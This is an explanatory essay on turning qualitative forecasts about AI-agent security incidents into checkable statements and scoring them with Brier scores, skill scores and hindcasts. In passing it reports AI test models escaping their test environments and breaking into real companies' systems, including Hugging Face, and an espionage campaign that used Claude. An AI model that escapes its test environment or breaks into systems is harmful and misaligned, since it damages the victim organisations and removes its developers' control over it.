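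State of AI, which publishes a yearly report on the field, predicted that an AI attack would lead to emergency diplomacy and said it would grade the prediction in its October 2026 report. It also distinguished an emergency UN debate from a scheduled one, so the Security Council's September 2025 debate on AI doesn't count. But forecasters who grade their own predictions have a reason to be generous, so an outsider would be a better judge.

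### From "serious possibility" to numbers

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA office that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official and his colleagues had assumed something much lower. Kent then put the same question to the other members of the board that had agreed the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

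Kent and a colleague drew up a scale with five steps. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points. They gave "possible" no number because they wanted analysts to use it only for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to stop writing "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the scale gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on making it official. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a CIA survey from the same period that found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about other terms.

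The labels in the worked example come from the scale that American intelligence analysts now use. It is set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that is usually called ICD 203. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compares it with the scale that Britain's Defence Intelligence used at the time.

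| Phrase | US scale | UK scale |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Under 10% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Not on the scale |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% |
| Realistic possibility | Not on the scale | 25–50% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Not on the scale |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Over 90% |

The US and UK assigned different probabilities to every phrase they both used. An event with a 40% chance was "unlikely" on the US scale and "a realistic possibility" on the UK one, which sounds much more worrying. Other bodies use different definitions again. In the scales collected in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "very likely" starts at 90% for both the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the European Food Safety Authority.

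ODNI also tells analysts not to put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes the evidence behind the judgement. The forecaster in the worked example could write: "Another break-in is very likely (80–95%). We have low confidence in this estimate because it rests on six cases."

### How people read the words

Readers may not use a scale just because it has been published. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. Some saw only the words. Others could click on a link to the ICD 203 scale, see the range by pointing at the phrase, or read it in brackets beside the phrase.

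Wintle and colleagues measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021) objected in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that this penalised precise readers. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% was entirely within the official 55–80% but scored only 60%. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data using the share of each reader's range that fell within the official one.

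| What readers saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% |
| Words with a link to the scale | 39% | 60% |
| Words with a pop-up range | 40% | 60% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Brackets work best on either measure, partly because fewer than half of the people given the link clicked on it. The participants were volunteers, mostly Australian members of the public, so officials who use the scale every day may do better. But even readers who have the table can ignore it. In Ho and colleagues' data on climate reports, readers had access to the IPCC's table, but only about a quarter of their best estimates fell within its ranges.

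Readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment had the most trouble with "unlikely". Their best estimates averaged 29% when the word appeared in the reports and 22% when it appeared alone, both in the lower half of the official band. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which averages several earlier studies, gives about 20%. A forecaster who writes "unlikely" for a 40% chance will probably leave readers thinking the chance is about half as large.

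"Possible" is even vaguer. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret it to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Companies that use language models to summarise or judge forecasts still have this problem. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models and found that "possible" produced the most disagreement. The models' average was about 51%, against 37% for people, and they also gave most of the other words somewhat higher probabilities than people do.

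Forecasters can easily make clear what a word such as "unlikely" means by putting the range in brackets every time they use it. Adding a single figure, as in "unlikely (20–45%, best estimate 30%)", also makes the forecast easier to score later.

### The RAND question, clause by clause

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) has much more careful criteria than most predictions about AI attacks. The question, open from 19 December 2025, was whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. The final crowd probability was 4%, and the question resolved "no".

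The criteria clearly define which countries count. They list 19 and exclude other members of the European and African Unions, so a blackout in Germany would count but one in Poland would not. The attacker's intended target doesn't matter, so an attack on another country could count if it spread to a G20 member, as NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine.

The clause on AI is much looser. The attack must use AI "in a substantial way", but the examples include AI-written phishing messages, and any credible report calling the attack "AI-assisted" is enough. A journalist's wording could therefore decide whether an attack meets the clause. People already use such labels freely. The question's background section cites a survey in which half of the respondents at critical infrastructure organisations reported an AI-powered attack in the past year. A stricter rule would require the victim or an investigator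 to name a step that the AI carried out.

Attribution requires only one source, which can be a government, a major security firm or a technology company's security team. "Suspected" ties to a state are enough if the group is on an established list. These rules are realistic because governments rarely prove such cases in public, but the criteria don't cover what happens if two qualifying sources disagree.

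The disruption clause gives useful thresholds, such as an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million, but only as examples, and it sets no minimum size for the infrastructure. A two-hour outage of one clinic's booking system might count, or it might be a "minor inconvenience", which the criteria exclude. The criteria also count forced shutdowns but exclude disruption caused solely by defensive measures, so two careful judges could disagree about whether to count a hospital that disconnected its own network to stop an attack from spreading.

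The timing is the most serious weakness. All the conditions, including attribution, had to be met before 1 July, and the question closed and resolved that day. If an attack happened on 20 June and a government blamed a state for it on 10 July, the answer would still be "no" on a strict reading. The criteria don't name a judge to decide whether the strict reading applies.

The "no" therefore means that nobody had publicly reported and attributed a qualifying attack by 1 July. The loose AI clause made a "yes" more likely and the immediate judgement made it less likely, so the forecasters were partly predicting how someone would read the rules. The result is also weak evidence about agent cyber incidents in general. The criteria exclude pure espionage, so the espionage campaign that used Claude would not have counted even if it had happened in 2026.

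### How autonomous was the agent?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as driven "end to end" by an autonomous agent system. Gold (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* that the models left their test environment "with no human direction", although people had set them a hacking test. People still made several important decisions in the espionage campaign, although Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said, according to The Decoder, that the attacks ran with essentially the click of a button.

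A forecast that requires "full autonomy" could exclude nearly every incident. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) ranks the autonomy of security tools from level 0 to level 5 and places the "autonomous" hacking tools of mid-2025 at levels 3 and 4, because people still had to review unusual cases and strategic decisions. A threshold such as "80% of the work" is hard to apply, since outsiders can't tell whether the percentage refers to steps, hours or something else.

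*COAST*, a scale from the security company Securify, is based on a simpler test of who decides what to do next and what brings a person in. A forecaster could turn this into a rule that the agent must have chosen and carried out at least ten steps between the last human instruction and the break-in. The number is arbitrary, but the rule would include the Hugging Face attack and exclude a hacker who asks a chatbot for advice before each move. Few public reports give the number of steps, so the judge should also accept a statement from the victim or developer that no person was choosing the steps, but not a headline that merely calls the attack "autonomous".

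### Whose agent, and how many incidents?

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI didn't know either and contacted Hugging Face to ask about the break-in.

A forecast should therefore have separate statements for whether an agent carried out the attack, whose agent it was and whether anyone intended the attack. The last two should allow "unknown" as an answer. The developer's admission is good evidence of whose agent it was. Without an admission, whoever judges the forecast could require a government finding or two independent investigations. The forecaster should also decide whose account of the details to use, because OpenAI and Hugging Face at first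 described the route into Hugging Face's systems differently.

Incidents are also hard to count. Semafor's *Anthropic says its AI model hacked three companies* reported that OpenAI's swarm had broken into at least five companies, while many other reports treated the attack as a single breach. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) explains part of the difference by reporting that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services besides Hugging Face. Modal, which hosts other companies' software, was initially thought to be a victim, but Hugging Face then clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was intact and that the agents had used an unprotected service run by one of its customers.

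Two rules would deal with most of this. First, all break-ins by agents that share a task, a communication channel or stolen credentials count as one incident, and the forecaster reports the number of victims separately. Second, the victim is whoever controlled the account or machine, not the company hosting it. Under these rules, the OpenAI case is one incident with several victims, excluding Modal.

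### One date for the event, another for the verdict

Incidents can take months to become public (Anthropic's January incident took about eight), so a forecaster who judges a statement on its deadline may miss some. The forecast should give a last date for the event and a later date for the final verdict. For the recurrence statement, the agent would have to get in by 31 January 2028, and the break-in would have to be public by 31 January 2029. Every dated case so far became public within twelve months, but most of those cases are less than a year old, so it is too early to tell how common longer delays are.

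Forecasters learn more slowly when they have to wait a year for the verdict, but they can publish an interim result at the deadline, worded as "none known so far". The judge can rule "yes" without waiting the full year, but should wait about a month after the first report in case of a correction like the one about Modal.

The judge also needs to use the right date for each incident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry dated 1 September, but it covers break-ins at three organisations between April and July. Anyone counting entries by date would find one incident in September instead of three earlier ones. Even a well-documented attack can have more than one possible start date. Forlini's timeline starts the OpenAI attack on 9 July, but the agents were inside Hugging Face from 11 July. Dating each incident by the first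 unauthorised access to the victim's systems gives a single answer.

### Rewriting an industry prediction

Late in 2025, the research firm Forrester predicted that a company's use of AI agents would cause a publicly disclosed data breach in 2026 and lead to employees losing their jobs. This is more specific than many predictions. For example, *AI-fuelled cyber onslaught to hit critical systems by 2026* (Salmon, 2025) reported warnings of a "sharper escalation" in attacks, but nobody can check that without a measure of attacks and a starting level to compare against.

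Forrester's version still has gaps. It isn't clear how large the breach must be, or whether the prediction would be half right if a breach happened and nobody lost their job. "Cause" is vague too. Forrester's analyst Paddy Harrington himself attributed such breaches to "a cascade of failures", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester*. He also warned about agents working without the right guardrails. A checkable version could have three statements:

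1. Between 1 January and 31 December 2026, an AI agent doing everyday work for an organisation gives outsiders access to personal data on at least 1,000 people, through a step that no person approved. The organisation, a regulator or a court confirms this by 31 December 2027.
2. The organisation's or regulator's account of the earliest such breach, published by 31 December 2028, says that the agent had access it didn't need for its task.
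3. By 31 December 2028, the organisation or a court confirms that at least one employee lost their job because of that breach.

If no breach satisfies the first statement, the judge should mark the other two "not applicable" instead of false. The forecaster can test the wording on known cases. Meta's internal leak in early 2026 does not satisfy the first statement, because an employee carried out the step that exposed the data and only other employees could see it. The Hugging Face attack does not satisfy it either, because the agents were taking a test.

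Each statement also needs its own probability, since Forrester's combined prediction is less likely than the breach alone. A rewrite made in December 2026, like the worked example, benefits from hindsight, so it can't fairly test Forrester's prediction.

### Checking the "because"

Forecasts often include a cause, but the event can happen for a different reason. For example, someone might predict that agents will break into more organisations in 2027 because defenders take too long to install fixes for known flaws. A rise in break-ins would support the prediction, but it wouldn't show that slow fixes were the cause.

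A forecast that names a cause needs a separate observable sign of that cause. One such sign would be "Of the first five agent break-ins in 2027 whose method becomes public, at least three will use a flaw that had a fix available for at least 30 days beforehand." Two or fewer would count against the claimed cause. If fewer than five methods are public by the judging date, the statement stays unresolved.

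WannaCry would have shown this sign, because Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but the incidents of summer 2026 mostly would not have. Installing fixes faster wouldn't have helped against the previously unknown flaw through which OpenAI's agents escaped, or against the weak passwords and services without a login that Anthropic found its models had exploited. A forecaster who had predicted the 2026 break-ins "because defenders patch slowly" would have been right about the event but largely wrong about the reason. A security agency that acted on that reason might have spent its money on faster updates instead of on checking its agents' test environments.

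Even three out of five wouldn't prove the cause, since old flaws might be just as common in organisations that agents never attack. For stronger evidence, the forecaster could compare how often agents break into similar organisations, some that install fixes within a week and others that take months. If the two groups are broken into equally often, slow patching probably isn't the main reason agents get in.

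## Scoring a qualitative forecast against outcomes

Once a judge has ruled on each statement, the forecaster can turn the rulings into a score. Scoring is easiest when the forecast uses verbal probabilities from a published scale and hardest when it is a long story with no probabilities.

### Turning words into a score

The forecaster assigns one probability to each verbal label before anyone knows the outcomes, using the midpoint of the label's range if the forecast gives no best estimate. The judge then calculates the Brier score for each statement and averages the scores. The table shows this calculation for the six statements in the worked example, using invented outcomes because most of the real ones are not yet known.

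| Statement | Label | Number used | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Very likely | 87.5% | Yes | 0.016 |
| Severity | Unlikely | 32.5% | No | 0.106 |
| Defence | Unlikely | 32.5% | No | 0.106 |
| Enforcement | Likely | 67.5% | No | 0.456 |
| Regulation anywhere | Roughly even | 50% | Yes | 0.250 |
| US regulation | Very unlikely | 12.5% | No | 0.016 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.158** |

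Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. This forecaster did better, even though the miss on enforcement accounts for almost half of the total.

A forecaster has to put a number on "likely" before the outcome is known, because the word covers everything from 55 to 80%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster would prefer to be scored at 55%, which gives a Brier score of 0.30, while a critic would choose 80%, which gives 0.64 (lower is better). Scoring the whole range at once doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 30% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 30% and 0.25 from saying 10%. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* proves that no single-number score for a range of probabilities has this property.

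An average Brier score mixes two abilities. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Discrimination* is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. To separate them, the judge groups the forecasts by stated probability. If *f* is the probability stated in a group, *o* is the share of that group's events that happened, and *ō* is the share across all groups, then

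Brier score = *ō*(1 − *ō*) − average of (*o* − *ō*)² + average of (*f* − *o*)²

where both averages run over all the forecasts. The first term depends only on how common the events were, the next rewards discrimination and the last penalises poor calibration. Suppose a forecaster says 80% ten times and nine of the events happen, then says 20% ten times and one happens. The score is 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.10. The forecaster separated the events well but was slightly too cautious. Someone who said 50% all 20 times would be perfectly calibrated and of no use to anybody.

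Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, there is about a 96% chance that between four and nine of them will happen. Six statements with five different labels are too few to show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

### What 1,514 Canadian forecasts showed

Intelligence agencies rarely measure the accuracy of their forecasts, but one Canadian unit did. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) assessed 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability from a fixed nine-step scale, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". These probabilities appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Two experts from outside the unit judged the outcomes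 and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked.

The average Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down into 0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.016 (calibration error). The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their main fault was giving probabilities too close to 50%. When Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts towards the extremes, for example by changing 75% to 90%, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose this adjustment after seeing the outcomes, so it would probably help less with new forecasts.

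Vague forecasts could have distorted the result. About 16% of the unit's unconditional forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number, and about 20% of those with numbers had no clear outcome. Counting the vague words as 50% raised the Brier score to 0.097, and giving the unclear outcomes partial credit raised it to 0.090, but both scores are still very good.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and again found that they were well calibrated but too cautious. It found no evidence that easy topics explained the analysts' skill. This is strong evidence that a fixed scale makes it possible to score verbal forecasts, but weaker evidence about forecasts of agent incidents, because the Canadian analysts were specialists in their regions and mostly looked no more than a year ahead.

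### When the text gives no probability

Many forecasts say that something "may well" happen and leave it there. A judge can still score them by asking independent readers what probability the text implies. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, tried this on 14 documents, including two declassified US National Intelligence Estimates and nine forecasts from the private firm Stratfor. They worked in four steps:

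1. They extracted 237 forecast events, keeping the original wording.
2. At least three experienced readers gave the probability that each document implied, setting aside their own opinions.
3. Other people judged whether each event had happened. These judges saw only a neutral list of events, so they didn't know what the documents had predicted.
4. The researchers averaged the readers' probabilities and scored them as if the authors had written them.

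One document implied that Syria would go on sheltering exiled members of Iraq's former ruling party. The readers inferred probabilities of 90%, 95% and 70%, an average of 85%. Both judges decided that Syria had done so, which gives a Brier score of about 0.02. The same document described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers inferred probabilities of 70%, 30% and 50%. The judges disagreed about whether Turkey had eliminated it, so the researchers couldn't score the forecast.

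Agreement was 0.70 among the three main readers and 0.62 among the six people who read the two intelligence estimates, on a scale where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. The judges agreed on 79% of the events that both felt able to rule on. The inferred probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 11 percentage points, which is respectable for forecasts that weren't written to be scored.

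However, authors' choices about what to put in a report distort most scores. Lehner and colleagues found that the documents left out obvious forecasts and concentrated on events their authors thought likely, so 61% of the inferred probabilities fell between 70% and 90%. A perfectly calibrated author who published only forecasts near 75% would have a mediocre Brier score of about 0.19 and almost no discrimination. Lehner and colleagues therefore trust calibration more than the other measures for such documents.

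Readers' own views may also affect the probabilities they infer from a report. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used the method to compare intelligence reports with a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded on the same 99 questions. On 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, the inferred probabilities differed by 50 points or more. Each reader had also given a personal forecast just before reading the report. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, calculated a correlation of 0.52 between readers' personal forecasts and the probabilities they inferred. The personal forecasts scored 0.194, about as good as the market's 0.188, while the inferred probabilities scored a worse 0.252. The reports' poor score may therefore be partly due to how readers interpreted them.

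Forecasters can avoid having readers interpret their wording as a probability by stating the probability themselves. For forecasts others have already published without one, the best readers are probably people who follow instructions carefully and have no opinion on the subject. If their estimates differ widely, the judge should record that the text made no usable forecast instead of scoring the average.

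### Checking the order

Some forecasts only rank events by how likely they are. To score one, a judge pairs each event that happened with each event that didn't, and counts how often the forecaster ranked the one that happened as more likely.

In the invented results above, two events happened and four didn't, so there are eight ways to pair an event that happened with one that didn't. The forecaster ranked the event that happened higher in seven of the eight pairs, or 88%. In the other pair, the forecaster ranked enforcement, which didn't happen, above regulation anywhere, which did. A random order would average 50%, but it would get at least seven pairs right two times in 15, so 88% means little with only six events. The Canadian analysts' figure was 94% over 1,514 forecasts.

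Scoring only how a forecaster ranks events requires no probabilities, so it suits forecasters who refuse to give any. But someone who ranks a break-in above a new law gets the same credit whether the break-in had a 90% chance or a 2% chance, so the score is of little use to an insurer.

The same counting works for forecasts about sequence, such as "a lab will disclose a break-in, then pause its tests, then face a fine". Three events can happen in six orders, so a random guess has a one in six chance of getting the whole order right.

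### Grading a scenario claim by claim

A scenario contains many claims, but people tend to judge it as a whole. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) says that the writer of a 2021 AI scenario "got it all right", then lists exceptions. For example, the scenario placed American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022.

For a stricter grade, an editor splits the scenario into separate, dated claims and removes anything that identifies the author. The editor then mixes these claims with claims from other forecasts and with the opposites of some of the scenario's claims. At least two judges mark each claim as true, false or too vague to decide. Separately, someone who hasn't read the scenario lists the most important events of the period.

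Suppose a scenario makes 20 claims, of which 12 are true, five are false and three are too vague to judge. The hit rate is 71% if the vague claims are excluded and 60% if they count as misses, and the judge should publish both. If the separate list contains ten important events and the scenario included four, it missed 60% of them. A scenario from early 2026 could have been right about every espionage campaign and still have omitted agents breaking out of test environments, which was the main story of that summer.

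Judges make mistakes too. If two judges are equally accurate and err independently, the 79% agreement in the study by Lehner and colleagues implies that each was right about 88% of the time, because 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79. Such judges would mark about 69% of a scenario's claims as true if 75% of them were true.

The main weakness is that authors can add easy claims, such as "AI companies will release more capable models", which would have been true in every recent year. One remedy is to ask a few informed people, on the day of publication, how likely each claim is, and to give little credit for claims they all expected. Another weakness is that judges may recognise a famous scenario even without its author's name.

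### Hindcasting with one case left out

In a *hindcast*, the forecaster applies a method to a past date, using only what people knew then, and compares the result with what happened. The simplest way to do this with a list of historical cases is to leave out one case and predict it from the rest.

Leaving Three Mile Island out of the worked example gives an 86% chance of recurrence, because a similar failure followed all five other cases. No American reactor melted down in the 18 months after Three Mile Island, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.73. Leaving out the Morris worm gives an 80% chance, because a similar failure followed four of the other five cases. A similar failure also followed the worm, so the score is 0.04. Weighting every case equally and repeating this for all six cases and all six statements produces 36 forecasts with an average score of 0.245.

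That is almost exactly what someone would get by saying 50% every time. The six cases barely predict one another, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the labels in the worked example. The test is somewhat unfair, though, because removing a case lowers the share of its answer among the rest, which moves each forecast away from the right answer. On severity, for example, the method gives 20% for the two cases in which something much worse followed and 40% for the four in which it didn't. This effect would be much smaller with 30 cases.

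A better hindcast would also test the similarity ratings. The ratings in the worked example compare each case with the Hugging Face attack, so experts would need to rate the five remaining cases for their similarity to the one left out. If the weighted forecasts still scored about 0.245, the ratings would not have improved them.

The bigger danger is that information from after the forecast date influences the forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. The choice of question can give away the answer. If the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" is scored in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one set of forecasting tests, at least 10% of the questions had answers that were this easy to deduce. Search results can also reflect later events. A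 search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

People who hindcast from memory also can't forget the outcomes they already know, but AI companies can try to keep outcomes out of their forecasting systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, some start-ups give their systems snapshots of old data and replay past questions. But Paleka and colleagues warn that an AI model may contain information about events after its stated cut-off date. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after that date or using only questions from after the model's release.

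For agent incidents, a forecaster could disguise the details of a historical case and give the hindcast to people who don't know the case, as Green and Armstrong did with the conflicts they studied. The questions should also cover uneventful periods, such as months without an incident, which news reports rarely mention.

### Scoring the reasoning separately

A forecaster can be right by luck or wrong despite sound reasoning. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than the final number, though the essay also promotes a forecasting system designed around those reasons and models.

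Stastny and Lehner's data allow a more direct test, because their readers gave personal forecasts before and after reading each report. One reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and moved down to 25%. If the event didn't happen, that reader's Brier score improved from 0.36 to 0.06. Readers moved away from a report's conclusion in 37 cases, and the new forecast was more accurate in 32 of them. When readers moved towards the conclusion, their forecasts got better 72 times and worse 81 times. Stastny and Lehner conclude that readers could learn from the analysis while rejecting the forecast. The 37 cases are a small part of the data, but the pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance.

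An agency could routinely check whether its analysis of agent incidents improves readers' forecasts. It would remove the conclusion from a report and give the rest to half of a group of readers. The other half would get a plain list of the same facts, because otherwise any improvement might come from fresh news in the report. The agency would compare the two halves' forecasts once the outcomes are known. If the readers who saw the analysis do no better, it probably isn't helping.

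### Better than what?

A Brier score means little until it is compared with what a simpler method would have scored on the same questions. The *skill score* makes this comparison:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / rival's Brier score)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as good as the rival's has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill. The table compares the invented average of 0.158 with the scores of four rivals. The scores for the crowd and the AI forecaster are also invented.

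| Rival | Its forecast | Rival's Brier score | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 50% every time, the share of "yes" across the six historical cases | 0.250 | 0.37 |
| No change | 0% every time, so nothing new happens | 0.333 | 0.53 |
| Crowd | The average of many people's forecasts on the same day | 0.150 | −0.05 |
| AI forecaster | The answer of an AI system on the same day | 0.140 | −0.13 |

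This forecaster did 53% better than one rival and 13% worse than another, so reporting only the first result would be true but misleading. Naming all the rivals in advance is the honest choice because it makes a favourable comparison harder to pick afterwards.

The Canadian analysts do well on this measure. A forecaster who gave every event a probability equal to the overall share of events that happened would have scored 0.240, so the analysts' skill was about 0.69. This is a demanding comparison because nobody knew that share beforehand.

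The American market and reports look much worse. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so a forecast of 18% for every event would have scored about 0.149, better than the market's 0.188 and the reports' 0.252. Even a forecast of 30% for every event would have scored about 0.163. Stastny and Lehner found the market more accurate than the reports, but they describe both as poorly calibrated because both overestimated how likely the events were.

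A small improvement over a strong baseline can still be valuable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results by only 3%. That gain was still half as large as the gain from adding the teams' past records to a model based only on which team was playing at home.

Crowd forecasts are hard to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters that gives them the current market price for some questions. None of the 527 forecasters did better than copying that price once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. A forecaster who has seen a crowd's estimate should therefore say so.

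AI systems are now cheap and serious rivals to human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same limitation. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants.

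Anyone forecasting agent incidents should ask at least one AI forecaster about the same statements on the day of publication and save its answers, because a system asked later may already have access to the outcome. Outscoring the AI may not show much skill on this subject, since both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### How little one outcome proves

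Suppose the true chance of some event is 10%. Anna says 10% and Ben says 3%. If the event happens, Anna scores 0.81 and Ben scores 0.9409, so Ben does worse by 0.1309. If it doesn't happen, Anna scores 0.01 and Ben scores 0.0009, so Ben does better by 0.0091. Although Anna's forecast is exactly right, Ben will be ahead 90% of the time after one such question, 35% of the time after ten and 25% of the time after 50.

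Anna's average advantage per question is

0.1 × 0.1309 − 0.9 × 0.0091 = 0.0049

The advantage varies a lot from one question to the next. Its two possible values are 0.14 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.14 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.042. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.042/√*n*. A common standard for calling a difference real is that it should be at least two standard errors, so

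0.0049 = 2 × 0.042/√*n*

which gives √*n* ≈ 17.1 and *n* ≈ 290.

With 290 questions, Anna has only about a 50% chance of passing the test, because her observed advantage will fall below its average about half the time. For an 80% chance, she would need about 590. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, would reduce the 290 questions to about 210, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens.

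At 20 independent questions a year, reaching 290 would take more than 14 years. The six statements in the worked example are therefore too few to show whether the forecaster is skilled. Scoring them can still reveal a gross error, such as several "very unlikely" events all happening.

The calculation also requires the questions to be independent, and questions about agents often aren't. A second attack on the scale of the Hugging Face incident could settle the statements on recurrence, severity and regulation at once. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can exploit such links. In 2023, someone answering many questions about American politics in 2025 could have picked a winner for the 2024 presidential election and answered everything else on that assumption. That strategy had about a 50% chance of a superb score and the same chance of a terrible one. The judge should group questions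 that share a cause and count each group as roughly one question.

Repeated underestimates of AI progress raise the same difficulty. Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that these might be one large correlated failure. If so, counting each miss separately would overstate the evidence about forecasters' methods.

### Smaller events and near misses

For two forecasters, one of whom gives the true chance *p* while the other says *q*, the number of questions needed at two standard errors is about

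16*p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − *q*)²

In each row of the table, the second forecaster gives 30% of the true chance.

| True chance | Second forecaster says | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 3% | 290 |
| 50% | 15% | 33 |

This kind of error shows up much sooner in forecasts of more common events, which is another reason to forecast smaller losses alongside a billion-dollar accident. Researchers have begun to forecast harms of different sizes. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters ranging from a billion pounds of losses to the death of a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its expert panel about catastrophes, smaller AI harms and losses from cybercrime.

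Near misses, such as blocked attempts, add more data in the same way.

Skill at forecasting small incidents may not carry over to large ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the general point that a forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the process behind past events resembles the one behind the future event. Weak passwords and open connections have caused most of the small break-ins. A billion-dollar accident might require an agent's actions to spread through software that thousands of companies share, and someone could predict the small break-ins perfectly without knowing anything about how that spread happens.

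Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, adds that forecasters can learn bad habits from short-term questions. The rule "things will change more slowly than you think" works well for the next month but may mislead over the next decade. Near-miss counts are also ambiguous, since blocked attempts, like known break-ins, can rise simply because monitors catch more of them.

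*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that data from ordinary events can't settle the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, because people with different starting beliefs will go on disagreeing. It suggests agreeing on precursors instead. A sceptic and a pessimist could each write down how many $10 million accidents involving AI agents they expect by the end of 2027, and how much a different number would change their estimate of the probability of a billion-dollar accident. If neither would change their estimate, the smaller accidents can't be used to test their disagreement.

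### "I was almost right"

People who know how something turned out tend to believe they saw it coming. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. In a study by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, students estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the chances they had given to outcomes they believed had happened.

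Vague wording makes it easier for forecasters to misremember what they predicted. Lehner and colleagues expect them to remember "a fair chance" as a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did. A dated record of the forecast probabilities protects against such false memories. Judges should grade the reasoning before the outcome is known, because an analysis that led to a correct forecast will look wiser afterwards than it was.

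The bias could also affect readers who infer probabilities years later. Lehner and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it. Calibration was about the same for documents that people read before the events as for those they read afterwards, though the two sets contained different documents.

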